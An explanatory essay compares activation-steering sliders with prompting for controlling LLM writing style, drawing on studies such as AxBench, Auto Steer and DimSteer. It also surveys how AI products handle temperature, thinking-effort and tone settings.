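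The damage to quality is clearest in tests of Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. It turns a phrase such as "be funny" into adjustments to sparse autoencoder features, and it chooses the strengths itself. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, gave 14 such goals to two Llama models while they answered 171 exam questions and explained their reasoning. GPT-4o-mini scored how well each answer met the goal and how coherent it was:

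| Model and measure | No instruction | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B: behaviour | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| 8B: coherence | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 8B: correct answers | 64% | 66% | 46% | 53% |
| 70B: behaviour | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 70B: coherence | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| 70B: correct answers | 86% | 87% | 73% | 79% |

Auto Steer changed the behaviour more than prompting did, but it also made the answers much less accurate. When the goal was humour, the smaller model got only 32 percent of the questions right. Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best balance between changing behaviour and keeping accuracy, and these scores support that. But on the larger model, prompting raised the average behaviour score only from 3.09 to 3.11, so the answers stayed accurate partly because prompting hardly changed them.

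The result also depends on the strengths Auto Steer set. A person with a slider could have turned the humour down when the answers stopped making sense. The test shows that Auto Steer's settings were too strong for exam questions, but not what a lower setting would have done.

Steering did better in the summaries, which covered 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. On Llama 1B, a prompt asking for optimism raised the average sentiment score from −0.08 to 0.27, while steering raised it to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and to 0.79 at a strength of 2. Prompting barely affected quality but gave weaker control than steering on the small models. Braun and colleagues found the two methods about equally strong on the larger ones.

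Combining a prompt with steering worked best. On Gemma 12B, an optimistic prompt with a steering strength of 0.5 changed the sentiment about as much as a strength of 1.5 without the prompt, so steering can stay well below the strength at which models start inventing facts. This fits the prediction that a sentence followed by a slider adjustment will do better than either alone, though the study didn't test people using sliders. The larger model in the Auto Steer test didn't show the same benefit. Adding a prompt slightly weakened the behaviour but recovered some of the lost accuracy.

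Steering has a clearer advantage when someone is trying to make the model ignore its instructions. Wang and colleagues tested ways to stop models producing harmful text, including under attacks designed to bypass their safeguards. On the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, the average success rate was 84 percent with no intervention, 89 percent with the better of two prompts and 98 percent with steering. Steering slightly lowered the model's general ability score, from 51.0 to 49.1. Steering vectors made from the prompts also worked better than the prompts themselves. *On representation steering* (2025), a later review of the field by AxBench's lead author, Wu, also concluded that steering still lagged behind prompting in general but looked promising for suppressing unwanted behaviour. This advantage matters more to the companies that run models than to a person adjusting their own email, because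 nobody is attacking the model in that case.

Newer steering vectors have narrowed the gap with prompting. An ordinary steering vector pushes every token by the same amount, while a prompt influences some tokens more than others. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes vectors that imitate a prompt by varying their strength from token to token. In one test, the best version made all three models express traits more strongly than prompting did. But these vectors couldn't reproduce every type of instruction, so users would still need prompts for many requests.

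### How much the effect varies between texts

Steering vectors have inconsistent effects. Braun and colleagues tested their reliability on Llama-2-7B-chat, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about a different behaviour. On average, every type of vector they tried made the wanted answer more likely, but in about a third of individual cases the vector made it less likely. That share ranged from 3 percent for some behaviours to 50 percent for others.

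Each pair of contrasting answers has its own difference in activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. The main predictor of success was how similar the differences were in direction. If they are scattered, the average may represent none of them. Warmth could well have this problem, since jokes can make a note to a friend warmer but a condolence letter much worse. A designer could check the agreement between examples before offering a slider, and leave out traits whose examples disagree.

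A slider's label may not determine which direction it uses, either. When the researchers built vectors from the same examples but presented them to the model in different formats, the cosine similarities between the vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet the vectors performed about equally well on average. Two products' Warmth sliders could therefore both be reasonable and still change the same email in quite different ways.

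Personality traits seem to respond more steadily. Hoppe and colleagues found that the average score for each of three traits rose consistently with steering strength, and they call their vectors "precise, continuous control knobs". Their evidence is narrower than that phrase suggests. The model wrote answers of under 15 words to questionnaire statements such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative", and GPT-4 scored them. The researchers also excluded any setting that raised perplexity by more than 50 percent. This is a sensible way to choose a slider's limits, but it means the smooth curve covers only the range in which the text stayed coherent.

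*The Steerable Self*, which compared steering methods on small Llama models, also found that personality traits can respond by degrees and consistently in both directions. The method that produced this response was adding a difference of means, which raised average scores by about 25 percent at the best layer. Steering with probes didn't work reliably in this comparison, although Hoppe and colleagues had built their vectors from probes.

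The average effect of a slider can grow steadily with its strength even if the slider has the opposite effect in many cases. Suppose a setting makes two out of three emails warmer by 2 points and the third colder by 1, so the average rises by 1 point. If doubling the strength doubles all three changes, the average rises by 2 points. A graph of the averages is then a straight line, even though turning up the slider makes the third email colder.

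### Why the results can all hold

The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they asked different questions and chose the strength in different ways:

| Study | What it measured | How it set the strength |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Concept, relevance and fluency combined | A judge model's scores picked the best of 14 for each concept |
| Sprejer and colleagues | Behaviour, coherence and correct answers | Auto Steer chose it |
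| Braun and colleagues, on summaries | Change in a trait and in quality | The researchers tried 11 fixed values |
| Braun and colleagues, on reliability | Size and direction of the effect in each case | Mostly fixed at 1 |
| Hoppe and colleagues | Average response over a range | The researchers excluded values that hurt fluency too much |

A single Warmth vector could respond smoothly on average, yet do worse than a good prompt even at its best setting and fail on a third of emails. Results also depend on the trait. Optimism and extraversion are broad qualities that can show in almost any sentence, while many AxBench concepts require the model to bring in a particular subject.

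Results also depend on the model, though a larger model doesn't clearly give either method an advantage. In the summaries, larger models kept their quality at higher steering strengths, but they also followed prompts better. Llama-70B lost less accuracy than Llama-8B under Auto Steer, but it still lost a lot. In tests on Qwen3.6-27B, coherence fell as researchers increased the strength of a uniform push, so the problem isn't limited to old models. The strongest current models may behave differently, but outside researchers can't easily find out without access to their activations.

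### What these scores can't show about a person with a slider

In all these studies, researchers or software set the steering strength. Someone revising an email would set it while looking at the draft, so steering might work better than the benchmarks suggest. AxBench used one strength for every test instruction about a concept, but a person can choose a new one for each email. If the slider works backwards on one email, the sender can drag it the other way, whereas in a benchmark the reversal counts as a failure.

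Steering would also be harder to use because a sender sees one draft at a time, whereas Jin and colleagues averaged 100 responses to check each setting. The model picks its words partly at random, so a second draft at the same setting may be warmer or colder than the first. The sender could easily think the slider caused a change that happened by chance. A tool could reduce this problem by reusing the same random draws when the slider moves, though the drafts might still diverge after the first different word.

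A judge model's score also doesn't show whether people can tell neighbouring settings apart. GPT-4 may rate one answer 3.8 for extraversion and another 4.1 even though a reader sees no difference. The judge also applies a fixed definition of the trait, which may not match what the user wants. A sender who wants to sound as warm as an old colleague may get a message that sounds like a hotel receptionist, because both could score 80 for warmth.

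## Experiments that give users steering sliders

Two small experiments have let people control the steering strength, one with a chatbot that makes recommendations and one with DimSteer, the tool in the opening email example. Steering did clearly better than prompting on some measures in both experiments, but participants showed no clear preference for it.

### A chatbot with adjustable preferences

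In the chatbot experiment, 14 people used gemma-2-9b-it, a small open model from Google. The experiment used steering vectors for preferences such as cost, which ran from budget to luxury. Asked where to eat dinner, the model might suggest Olive Garden when steered towards budget and a Michelin-starred restaurant when steered towards luxury.

The experiment compared three ways of choosing the steering strength:

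- With a slider, the user sets the strength directly.
- With calibration, the user picks the better answer from each of several pairs, and the system works out a strength from those choices.
- With learning, the system estimates the user's preferences from their messages and adjusts the strength itself.

Participants also used a version that they could steer only by prompting. The researchers then measured how closely each version's output followed the preferences people had stated:

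| Version | Correlation with stated preferences |
|---|---|
| Calibration by paired choices | 0.59 |
| Slider | 0.46 |
| Learning from messages | 0.14 |
| Prompting only | 0.03 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the output rose and fell exactly in line with people's preferences, and 0 would mean no such relationship. Measured by the square of the correlation, preferences accounted for about 35 percent of the variation in output with calibration, 21 percent with the slider and almost none with prompting. With only 14 people, the gap between calibration and the slider may be due to chance.

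A high correlation doesn't guarantee that anyone gets the right amount. Suppose three people want luxury levels of 20, 50 and 80 out of 100, and the chatbot gives them 60, 70 and 80. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the first person gets 40 points more luxury than they wanted.

Participants always tried prompting first, so they had more practice by the time they tried steering. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the learning version also came after prompting and did little better. A likelier explanation is that people revealed little about their preferences in their messages. Prompting and learning both relied on those messages, while the slider and the paired choices let people express their preferences directly.

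If that is right, much of the benefit may have come from asking users for their preference. The experiment did not test a form with the question "budget or luxury?" that added the answer to the prompt without a steering vector. Such a form might have matched the slider, because Wu and colleagues had found that prompting beat steering on Gemma-2-9B when the prompt named the wanted concept.

Participants rated the slider about the same as prompting, although the slider's output followed their preferences much better. One possible reason is that a correlation summarises many answers, while a person sees a few restaurants and can be happy with any of several. People may also care about things the measure left out, such as whether the restaurant is near home.

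### How DimSteer finds its sliders

The chatbot's designers had to decide in advance that cost would matter. Mallavarapu and Gu wanted sliders that suited a particular piece of writing without anyone having to name them first, so DimSteer looks for ways the model's own drafts differ.

The tool has the model write 30 drafts from the same prompt, at a fairly high temperature so that they vary. It averages each draft's activations into a single list, as when building an ordinary steering vector. It then uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which these lists vary most.

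If *h*ᵢ is the list for draft *i* and *m* is the average of all 30 lists, the first direction is the *v* of length 1 that makes

Σᵢ (*v* · (*h*ᵢ − *m*))²

as large as possible. The expression in brackets is how far a draft lies from the average, and multiplying by *v* measures how much of that distance lies along the chosen direction. The second direction captures as much as possible of the remaining spread while staying at right angles to the first, and the third continues in the same way.

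Suppose four drafts are each described by two numbers. Once the average is subtracted, the drafts lie at (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The squares add up to 20, and the first number contributes 18, so the first direction runs along that number and accounts for 90 percent of the variation. DimSteer shows each direction's share beside its slider. The share measures how much the drafts differed along that direction, but it doesn't measure whether a writer will find the slider useful.

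Another model, Llama-3-8B, compares drafts from the two ends of each direction and names the direction in one or two words. It also judges which end has more of the named quality, so that moving the slider to the right always adds it. A filter then removes sliders with similar labels, but it compares only spelling, so "Vividness" and "Sensory" can both appear even if a reader would struggle to tell them apart.

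When a writer moves the sliders, the system changes the activations at layer 21 for each new token:

*h*′ = *h* + |*h*| (*α*₁*v*₁ + *α*₂*v*₂ + *α*₃*v*₃),

where |*h*| is the length of the current activations and each *α* is a slider position between −1.5 and 1.5. Multiplying by |*h*| keeps the push in proportion to the activations. At a setting of 0.5, one slider's push is half as long as the activations themselves, and at the maximum it is one and a half times as long. Mallavarapu and Gu chose these limits by reading sample outputs for fluency and for whether they still did the task.

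The labels describe drafts that the model wrote without steering. Anthropic's tests of features showed that a direction can have a fitting label and still have a different effect when a system pushes the model's activations along it. Writers can check the result in the view of changes, but it compares the current draft with the original, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the latest adjustment.

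The method can find only qualities that vary between the drafts. If all 30 versions of the email to the colleague are polite, the panel won't include a Politeness slider, even if the sender would like to be blunter. The sender can type "politeness" to create one, and DimSteer then builds an ordinary steering vector from contrasting examples.

### Whether the sliders match what people ask for

A month before the DimSteer paper, *Sampling Reveals Style* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) tested the discovery method by itself. Eight people read 20 prompts and listed the "magic sliders" they would like for each, without seeing what the method had found. They made 245 different requests. On Qwen3.5-4B, the model DimSteer uses, 72.8 percent of the discovered directions matched at least one request.

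The matching was fairly generous, because software compared the meanings of the labels and accepted near-synonyms, such as "Snarkiness" for "Sarcasm". But at the same threshold, the method did much better than a version that analysed the drafts' text without using activations. That version matched only 38.4 percent of the time and mostly found differences in length and vocabulary.

The method also depends heavily on the model. With DeepSeek-7B-Chat, an older model, only 35.3 percent of the directions matched a request, because the drafts differed more in structure and formatting than in style. Even on Qwen, Mallavarapu and Gu didn't control for length or formatting, so a slider called Enthusiasm might partly control length. When they ran the method nine times with different random drafts, a label reappeared 82.5 percent of the time, so a writer who restarts with the same prompt might get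 a slightly different set of sliders.

People also compared texts from the two ends of each direction with its label, and judged the label mostly or highly accurate in 75.6 percent of ratings. This suggests that the ends differ roughly as labeled. A search by repeated halving also requires the quality to grow steadily between the ends, but the researchers didn't test intermediate settings. In preliminary trials, the discovered directions had weaker effects than vectors made from contrasting examples.

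### What writers gained

Half of the 16 participants in the DimSteer experiment used prompts first and half used sliders first, which was a better design in that respect than the chatbot experiment's. The participants revised two descriptions, a team announcement, an urgent workplace message and a piece of their own choosing.

The largest differences were in mental demand and frustration. The median rating for each was 5 out of 7 with prompts and 2 with sliders, and all 16 participants rated both lower with sliders. These ratings are self-reported, and participants could probably guess which interface the researchers had built, but they also worked faster with sliders.

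Participants saved time even though they made more adjustments, with a median of 4.5 slider changes per task and 3.5 prompts. A rough calculation shows where the time went:

| | Prompts | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 343 seconds | 193 seconds |
| Median number of revisions | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Time per revision | 98 seconds | 43 seconds |
| Of which, waiting for the model | about 12 seconds | about 15 seconds |
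| Left for thinking, acting and reading | about 86 seconds | about 28 seconds |

The waiting time for prompts is calculated as if a revision took as long as a first draft. On these figures, the sliders saved time only because people spent less time between waits. Mallavarapu and Gu ran their server on a modest graphics processor in an online notebook, and a faster server would increase the sliders' advantage. DimSteer also stores drafts, so a writer who returns to an earlier setting sees the old version without the 15-second wait, which makes changes easier to reverse.

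Writers didn't clearly get closer to what they wanted. Besides rating their success equally, they gave median scores of 6 for sliders and 5 for prompts when asked whether they could make the text match what they had in mind, a difference that could easily be chance. Their direct choices between the two interfaces show how much the answer depends on the question:

| Question | Chose sliders | Chose prompts |
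|---|---|---|
| Which helped you notice new style dimensions? | 16 | 0 |
| Which took less effort? | 14 | 2 |
| Which did you prefer overall? | 11 | 5 |
| Which gave you more control over the text? | 9 | 7 |
| Which would you use for your own writing? | 8 | 8 |

Only the first two results are statistically reliable. The last three are compatible with an even split, though 16 people are too few to rule out a moderate preference.

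Side effects may have contributed to the divided views on control. Participants' median rating was 5 out of 7 for whether the labels described the sliders' effects accurately, but 4.5 for whether the sliders changed only what their labels described. Nine people kept the view of changes open throughout the slider tasks, compared with six during the prompting tasks. They may have been checking for unwanted changes or trying to see what a slider had done.

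The instruction to rely on the sliders probably mattered too, because a writer who wanted to add a fact or move a sentence had no good way to do it. Five people made custom sliders, which suggests that the discovered ones didn't cover everything they wanted, even for style.

### Whether people would have thought of the same changes

The experiment's most striking evidence for recognition over recall is that 15 of the 16 participants didn't think they would have asked for the same changes in a prompt. But this is in some tension with the earlier test, in which most of the discovered directions matched requests people had made on their own.

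This is partly because the earlier test counted a match if any of eight people had made the request, and one person thinks of fewer things than eight do. But individuals also did quite well, making an average of 3.9 requests per prompt, and the two discovered directions covered an average of 43.6 percent of each person's list. So people can often name these qualities when asked to list useful sliders. They may not think of these qualities while fixing a draft, when they are more likely to notice a particular sentence that sounds wrong.

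A smaller follow-up gives a more direct reason to treat the 15 out of 16 with caution. Eight new people saw labels from DimSteer alongside labels that GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial chat model, had proposed for the same four writing tasks. They didn't know which labels came from which source:

| Writing task | Labels discovered by DimSteer | Labels proposed by GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Night market | Vivid, Sensational, Atmosphere | Immersiveness, Sensory Intensity, Pacing |
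| Thunderstorm | Vividness, Sensory, Dissonance | Dramatic Contrast, Sensory Detail, Atmospheric Tension |
| Project launch | Formality, Enthusiasm, Tone | Warmth, Enthusiasm, Formality |
| Production crash | Urgency, Formality, Directness | Directness, Reassurance, Urgency |

People in the follow-up said they would have thought of the discovered qualities themselves in 50 of 96 judgements. The DimSteer participants had seen the same labels for these tasks, yet almost none of them thought they would have made the same requests. However, people in the follow-up judged each label separately, while those in the main experiment gave one overall rating after using the sliders. Using a slider may also reveal effects that its label doesn't convey. Still, the true share of changes that people wouldn't have requested is probably well below what 15 out of 16 suggests.

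The follow-up also compared DimSteer's labels with labels that GPT-5.6 Luna produced without any analysis of activations. People found GPT-5.6 Luna's labels useful slightly more often, in 81 judgements compared with 78 for DimSteer's. But DimSteer's labels were more often both useful and unexpected (28 judgements compared with 16), and people preferred its complete set in 21 of 32 choices. Five of the eight people chose DimSteer's sets more often, one chose GPT-5.6 Luna's, and two chose each equally often.

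These participants judged only the labels and couldn't move any sliders. A proper comparison would give both sets of labels the same controls and test which set helped writers more. Malleable Prompting could already turn GPT-5.6 Luna's suggestions into sliders by strengthening phrases, so discovering options from activations is worth the extra work only if it finds ones that people want and a language model wouldn't suggest.

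### Knowing what you want before you start

The chatbot experiment assumed that people already had preferences, which the system should match. If someone said they preferred cheap restaurants and then liked the look of an expensive one, recommending the expensive one would still count against the chatbot. The DimSteer experiment assumed that people would form some of their preferences while looking at the options, so measuring results against a fixed target would have missed the benefit it was designed to measure.

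Before DimSteer's sliders appeared, participants wrote down what they intended to change. One wanted "more seriousness" in a workplace message and recognised that as Formality. Another wanted a message to be "more straight to the point" and chose Directness. Both participants already had a usable instruction, so the sliders mainly gave them another name for the change and a way to set its amount. The participant who liked the Dissonance slider gained more because they had no such instruction to give.

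Interface theory predicts that a panel will help people with vague aims more than people with detailed plans. The written intentions could be used to test this, but Mallavarapu and Gu describe individual cases and don't compare the two groups. The chatbot results suggest that people sometimes know what they want but don't say it. For example, someone on a tight budget may forget to mention it when asking where to eat. A panel could help both people who are unsure what they want and people who forget to say it, though a reminder to state the budget would be enough for the diner.

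Paired choices may suit people who can recognise a good answer but don't know where to put a slider. They had the highest correlation in the chatbot experiment, and users don't have to learn what 40 percent luxury means. But users have to read several pairs of answers before the system has any information about their preferences. For one email, that could easily take longer than fixing the draft.

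### Factual answers, long documents and regular use

The two experiments concerned matters of taste, such as where to eat and how a text should sound. For factual work, a person needs to know whether changing the style has also changed the facts. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (Panigrahi and August, 2026) came closer to factual work with a slider that set the complexity of scientific answers. GPT-5 mini wrote five versions of each answer, for readers ranging from a college student to a senior researcher, and the slider switched between them without using a steering vector.

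Thirteen of the 16 participants, most of them academics, valued the slider's flexibility. Seven had typed their preferred level of complexity into the ordinary chatbot, including four who hadn't yet seen the slider, so they could express this preference without it. But ten wanted more distinct levels, and lowering the complexity could remove information. In a separate test of five model configurations on 98 scientific questions, the best configuration increased the share of unfamiliar words at every step for only 46 percent of questions. Panigrahi and August didn't measure whether the slider helped people reach correct conclusions.

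Each DimSteer slider applies to the whole draft, which is a problem for long documents. A writer can't make only the opening of a report warmer, as they could by selecting it in DirectGPT. Longer drafts also take longer to check for side effects. DimSteer's participants worked only on short pieces, so the experiment didn't test whether the extra reading in longer ones would cancel out the time saved on adjustments.

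DimSteer's participants were experienced with AI, and 13 used it every day for writing or editing, but the study didn't recruit professional writers. Professionals might have precise words for stylistic changes and gain less from labels, or they might notice finer differences and make better use of the sliders. The closest evidence on experts is *From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026), which reports interviews with eight experts about using activation steering to debug a vision model. However, debugging a model is quite different from revising a text, and the interviews didn't compare steering with prompting.

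Model size could change the result in either direction. Qwen3.5-4B and gemma-2-9b-it are far smaller than the models most people use. A stronger model would probably need fewer prompts to reach an acceptable draft, but it might also produce better text when steered.

Neither experiment studied regular use. Over several weeks, writers might learn what each slider does and work faster, or they might grow tired of a panel that changes with every prompt. They might also learn words from the sliders, so that someone who has used a Directness slider a few times thinks to type "more direct" without it.

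## Temperature, effort and tone settings in AI products

Only 30 people tried the steering sliders in the chatbot and DimSteer experiments. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have offered settings to millions of customers, and their decisions to add, change or withdraw them also provide evidence about controls. They are removing the best-known setting, temperature, from many of the newest models. They have also added settings for how long a model thinks, which serve a different purpose from temperature.

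### How temperature works

Temperature is a number, *T*, that divides the scores of the candidate words before softmax turns them into probabilities. With this change, as Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text*, a post on a research group's blog, sets it out, the probability of word *i* is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*).

Suppose three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities at three temperatures, rounded, are:

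| Temperature | First word | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.5 doubles them to 4, 2 and 0, which widens the first word's lead. Dividing the original scores by 2 halves them, which narrows the lead. The first word is the most likely at every temperature, and when the temperature is near zero, the system picks it almost every time.

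Small differences build up over a whole text. If an email involved 200 draws with these same scores, the system would pick the least likely word about 3 times at a temperature of 0.5, 18 times at 1 and 37 times at 2.

Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the most likely words until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, and discards the rest before the model samples a word. In the example at temperature 1, the first two words have a combined probability of 0.91, so a top-p of 0.9 would discard the third.

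A related setting, top-k, keeps a fixed number of words. Programmers set all three through an API, which lets their software send requests to a model. AWS's *Request and Response*, a reference page for using Claude through Amazon's cloud, gives temperature a range of 0 to 1 and a default of 1, so developers could make those Claude models more predictable than the default, but not less.

### What people take temperature to mean

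In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) tested the common view of temperature as a creativity setting. They assessed stories on four conditions they considered necessary for creativity: novelty, typicality, cohesion and coherence. Higher temperatures went with slightly more novelty and moderately more incoherence, but had no relationship with cohesion or typicality.

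This result is unsurprising given the formula. A higher temperature raises the probability of unlikely words, which can be fresh images or mistakes.

Raising the temperature makes drafts of an email to a colleague vary more, but it doesn't make them warmer. DimSteer samples at a fairly high temperature to get this variation, then uses steering vectors for more targeted control.

People also lower the temperature hoping for more accurate answers. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, tested nine models on multiple-choice questions, using five prompting techniques and temperatures from 0 to 1.6. Between 0 and 1, changing the temperature had no statistically significant effect on how well the models did.

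Lowering the temperature can make a model more consistent without making it more accurate. Suppose two questions each have two possible answers, and at temperature 1 the model has a 70 percent chance of answering the first correctly and a 30 percent chance of answering the second correctly. On average it gets one of the two right. Near temperature 0 it always gets the first right and the second wrong, so it still gets one right. Someone who asks the second question five times will get the same wrong answer each time, and could easily mistake that consistency for confidence.

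Both studies date from the first half of 2024, before companies released reasoning models. These models write a long draft, usually hidden from the user, before they answer, so temperature can affect the draft as well as the answer. Google released the first of its Gemini 3 models in November 2025, and its *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving temperature at 1.0 because lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning.

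Google doesn't explain the looping there, but the formula suggests that a lower temperature makes repetition harder to escape. Suppose the likeliest next word continues a repetition, and the scores are again 2, 1 and 0. The chance of breaking out at each step is about 33 percent at temperature 1, but only 13 percent at 0.5.

A programmer disagrees with Google's advice in *Gemini 3.1 pro preview & temperature setting tooltip*, a post on Google's developer forum. They complain that at a temperature of 1.0 the model made many code changes they hadn't asked for, such as removing logic and logs. This is one person's experience, without a controlled comparison, and Google may have had a different kind of task in mind.

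### Which models still accept sampling settings

Google now says that its new models, starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, ignore temperature, top-p and top-k, and that future models will return an error if a request includes them. Tech Dev Notes (2026) dates the change to 21 July 2026. The more recent Gemini 3.7 Flash also ignores the three settings, according to Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash*.

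Anthropic withdrew these settings in stages. It told developers that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, accepted temperature or top-p but not both. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform* update log, Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April 2026, and Opus 4.8 return an error for any value other than the default. Developers should omit all three settings for Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026. Some older models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, still accept them.

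OpenAI had restricted temperature earlier. When it released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it fixed the temperature at 1.

Anthropic gives no reason for the change in its update log. AI Beat (2026) paraphrases the company as saying that the parameters were a poor abstraction for controlling output and that prompting is more reliable. Google's warning about looping is a clearer explanation for discouraging low temperatures, but it doesn't by itself explain why developers should lose top-p or higher temperatures.

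For more predictable output, Google now recommends writing explicit rules in a system instruction, which is standing text that the model receives with each request. This can work because a rule changes the model's scores for candidate words, whereas temperature divides all the scores by the same number. Suppose the three candidates are "yes", "perhaps" and "well". If a rule to answer only yes or no raises the score of "yes" from 2 to 6, its probability at temperature 1 rises from 0.67 to 0.99. The rule can make the first word more predictable without doing the same to every later word.

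Even so, written rules don't fully replace a low temperature. The system still draws at random, so two runs can produce different texts that both follow the rules. Google Cloud also suggests a response schema, a fixed format for the answer. The schema can guarantee that an answer has a field for the new deadline, but not that the date in it is the same each time.

How each company withdrew the temperature setting also affects how easily a developer notices the change. Software that sends a temperature of 0.2 to Gemini 3.6 Flash keeps running, although the setting has no effect, so the developer may go on believing that it works. The same request to Claude Opus 4.7 fails with an error, which is more disruptive but alerts the developer to the change.

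### Settings for how long a model thinks

Effort, which Google calls thinking level, controls how much work a reasoning model does on its hidden draft. *Temperature vs thinking level for LLM products* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2026) contrasts this limit on how long the model may work with temperature, which controls how random the next word should be. Low effort suits a question about the status of a support ticket, while high effort suits a difficult spreadsheet.

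Anthropic introduced an effort setting in beta on 24 November 2025 and made it generally available on 5 February 2026. On new models, it replaced a budget that developers set as an exact number of tokens. Google has likewise replaced a numerical thinking budget with a few named levels.

Setting an exact token budget for thinking wasn't very useful, because a developer could allow 8,000 tokens without knowing whether a question needed 2,000 or 20,000. A named effort level leaves that estimate to the model, but it also makes developers less able to set a firm limit on thinking alone.

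The levels vary between products. The list for OpenAI's API comes from AI Toolbox, a third-party site:

| Product | Levels |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, depending on the plan | Instant, Medium, High, Extra High, Pro |
| OpenAI's API | none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh, max |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | low, medium, high |

"Medium" is the second level in ChatGPT and the fourth in OpenAI's API. The names show the order of levels within a product, but people can't use them to compare amounts across products.

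Effort levels can also change meaning between models from the same company. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* reports that Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same level, especially at the top two levels. The default level also fell from high to medium. Anthropic therefore advises developers to retest the levels when they change models. Jin and colleagues similarly had to remeasure their steering curves after updating the controller.

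Raising the effort setting can also have side effects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* describes the model starting subagents (helper copies that work on part of a task) to review its own work at higher effort levels in a coding product. This may improve the result, but subagents can account for a large part of the cost, and a user who raises the setting may expect only a longer wait.

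The effort setting and the token limit also interact, like the dials on Norman's refrigerator. Developers can limit the total number of tokens in a response, and hidden thinking counts towards that limit. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, a model that uses 1,700 for thinking has 300 left for the answer. If higher effort raises the thinking to 2,000, the response ends before any answer appears.

According to the same guide, a prompt such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually stopped Claude Fable 5.1 from thinking, but in Anthropic's testing, such a prompt didn't stop Claude Fable 5.2 at medium effort or above. Anthropic tells developers to delete the prompt line and lower the effort level instead.

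Google advises developers to use prose instead of a setting for predictable output, while Anthropic advises them to use a setting instead of prose for shorter thinking. Both recommendations make some sense. Developers who want predictability usually need particular things to stay the same, such as the wording of a greeting or the order of a list, and they can name those things in a sentence. Thinking time is a single amount with no unit that most users could judge, and a model may have learned to keep thinking regardless of instructions in the prompt. But Anthropic's guide gives no scores comparing the two methods, so it doesn't show how often prose fails or whether a better-worded prompt would work.

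Length is easier to put into words because it has units, so theory predicts that a length control will have little advantage over an instruction such as "at most 90 words". OpenAI added a verbosity setting with low, medium and high levels to its API alongside GPT-5 in August 2025. Its main benefit is probably that a developer can choose a general level of detail for thousands of different questions without writing a limit for each one.

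### ChatGPT's thinking slider

In September 2025, OpenAI considered a slider for setting the GPT-5 Thinking model's thinking time but chose a simpler toggle, according to TechBriefly (2025). The Standard mode had an internal effort value of 18, and the Extended mode had a value of 64.

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI introduced a slider that let Plus and Pro subscribers choose how much thought ChatGPT put into each answer on the web, mobile and desktop (*Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI recommended low settings for everyday questions and higher ones for planning, research, writing and coding. Free users were to get a Think button, which gives a smaller model more time.

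OpenAI also tried to keep the slider from changing ChatGPT's tone. ChatGPT previously had separate experiences for instant answers and deeper thinking, and each could have its own tone. With the update, the same model handled both for paying subscribers. OpenAI intended raising the slider to feel like giving the model more time, not like switching models. If this works, someone who raises it to get a more carefully considered email won't also get a different writing style.

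The slider lets a user choose an amount but gives little help in deciding which amount is right. To find out whether High was worth the wait, the user would have to ask again at Medium and compare the answers. The difference may be visible when the user wants a warmer email. But a person who can't tell which answer to a tax question is correct also can't tell whether extra thinking helped, so they can't find the right setting by repeated halving.

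The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* questions whether the slider is useful at all. It argues that users largely ignored the earlier model menu, and that choosing the right model probably mattered far more than choosing among five levels of reasoning. This is a fair objection to adding controls without evidence, but people who ignored the menu may still use the slider. A menu of model names requires them to know what each model does, while thinking time is a more familiar idea.

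People also have to notice a control before it can help them recognise an option. Jalloh (2026), writing for small businesses at the end of November, listed a thinking slider among new features that people wouldn't know about unless they went looking. OpenAI had announced its slider almost four months earlier.

### Settings for tone

ChatGPT's tone settings are closer to the sliders in the experiments. In December 2025, OpenAI added adjustable characteristics, including warmth, enthusiasm and emoji use. Each could be set to more, less or default.

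Three choices give little control over degree. "More" warmth is no more exact than "warmer" in a prompt, and a user who finds it excessive can't turn it partway down. The characteristics also apply across conversations, whereas DimSteer's sliders apply to one draft. A person who wants a warm email to a colleague may not want warm explanations of spreadsheet formulas. The setting is better suited to a lasting preference, such as "less enthusiastic", that the user would otherwise have to type in every new chat.

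Bing Chat, the chatbot Microsoft launched in 2023, had conversation styles called Creative, Balanced and Precise, which Microsoft later withdrew. The names put creativity and precision at opposite ends of one scale, with no option for a lot of both. Someone writing a retirement speech may want both inventive jokes and correct dates, and can ask for them in a one-sentence prompt.

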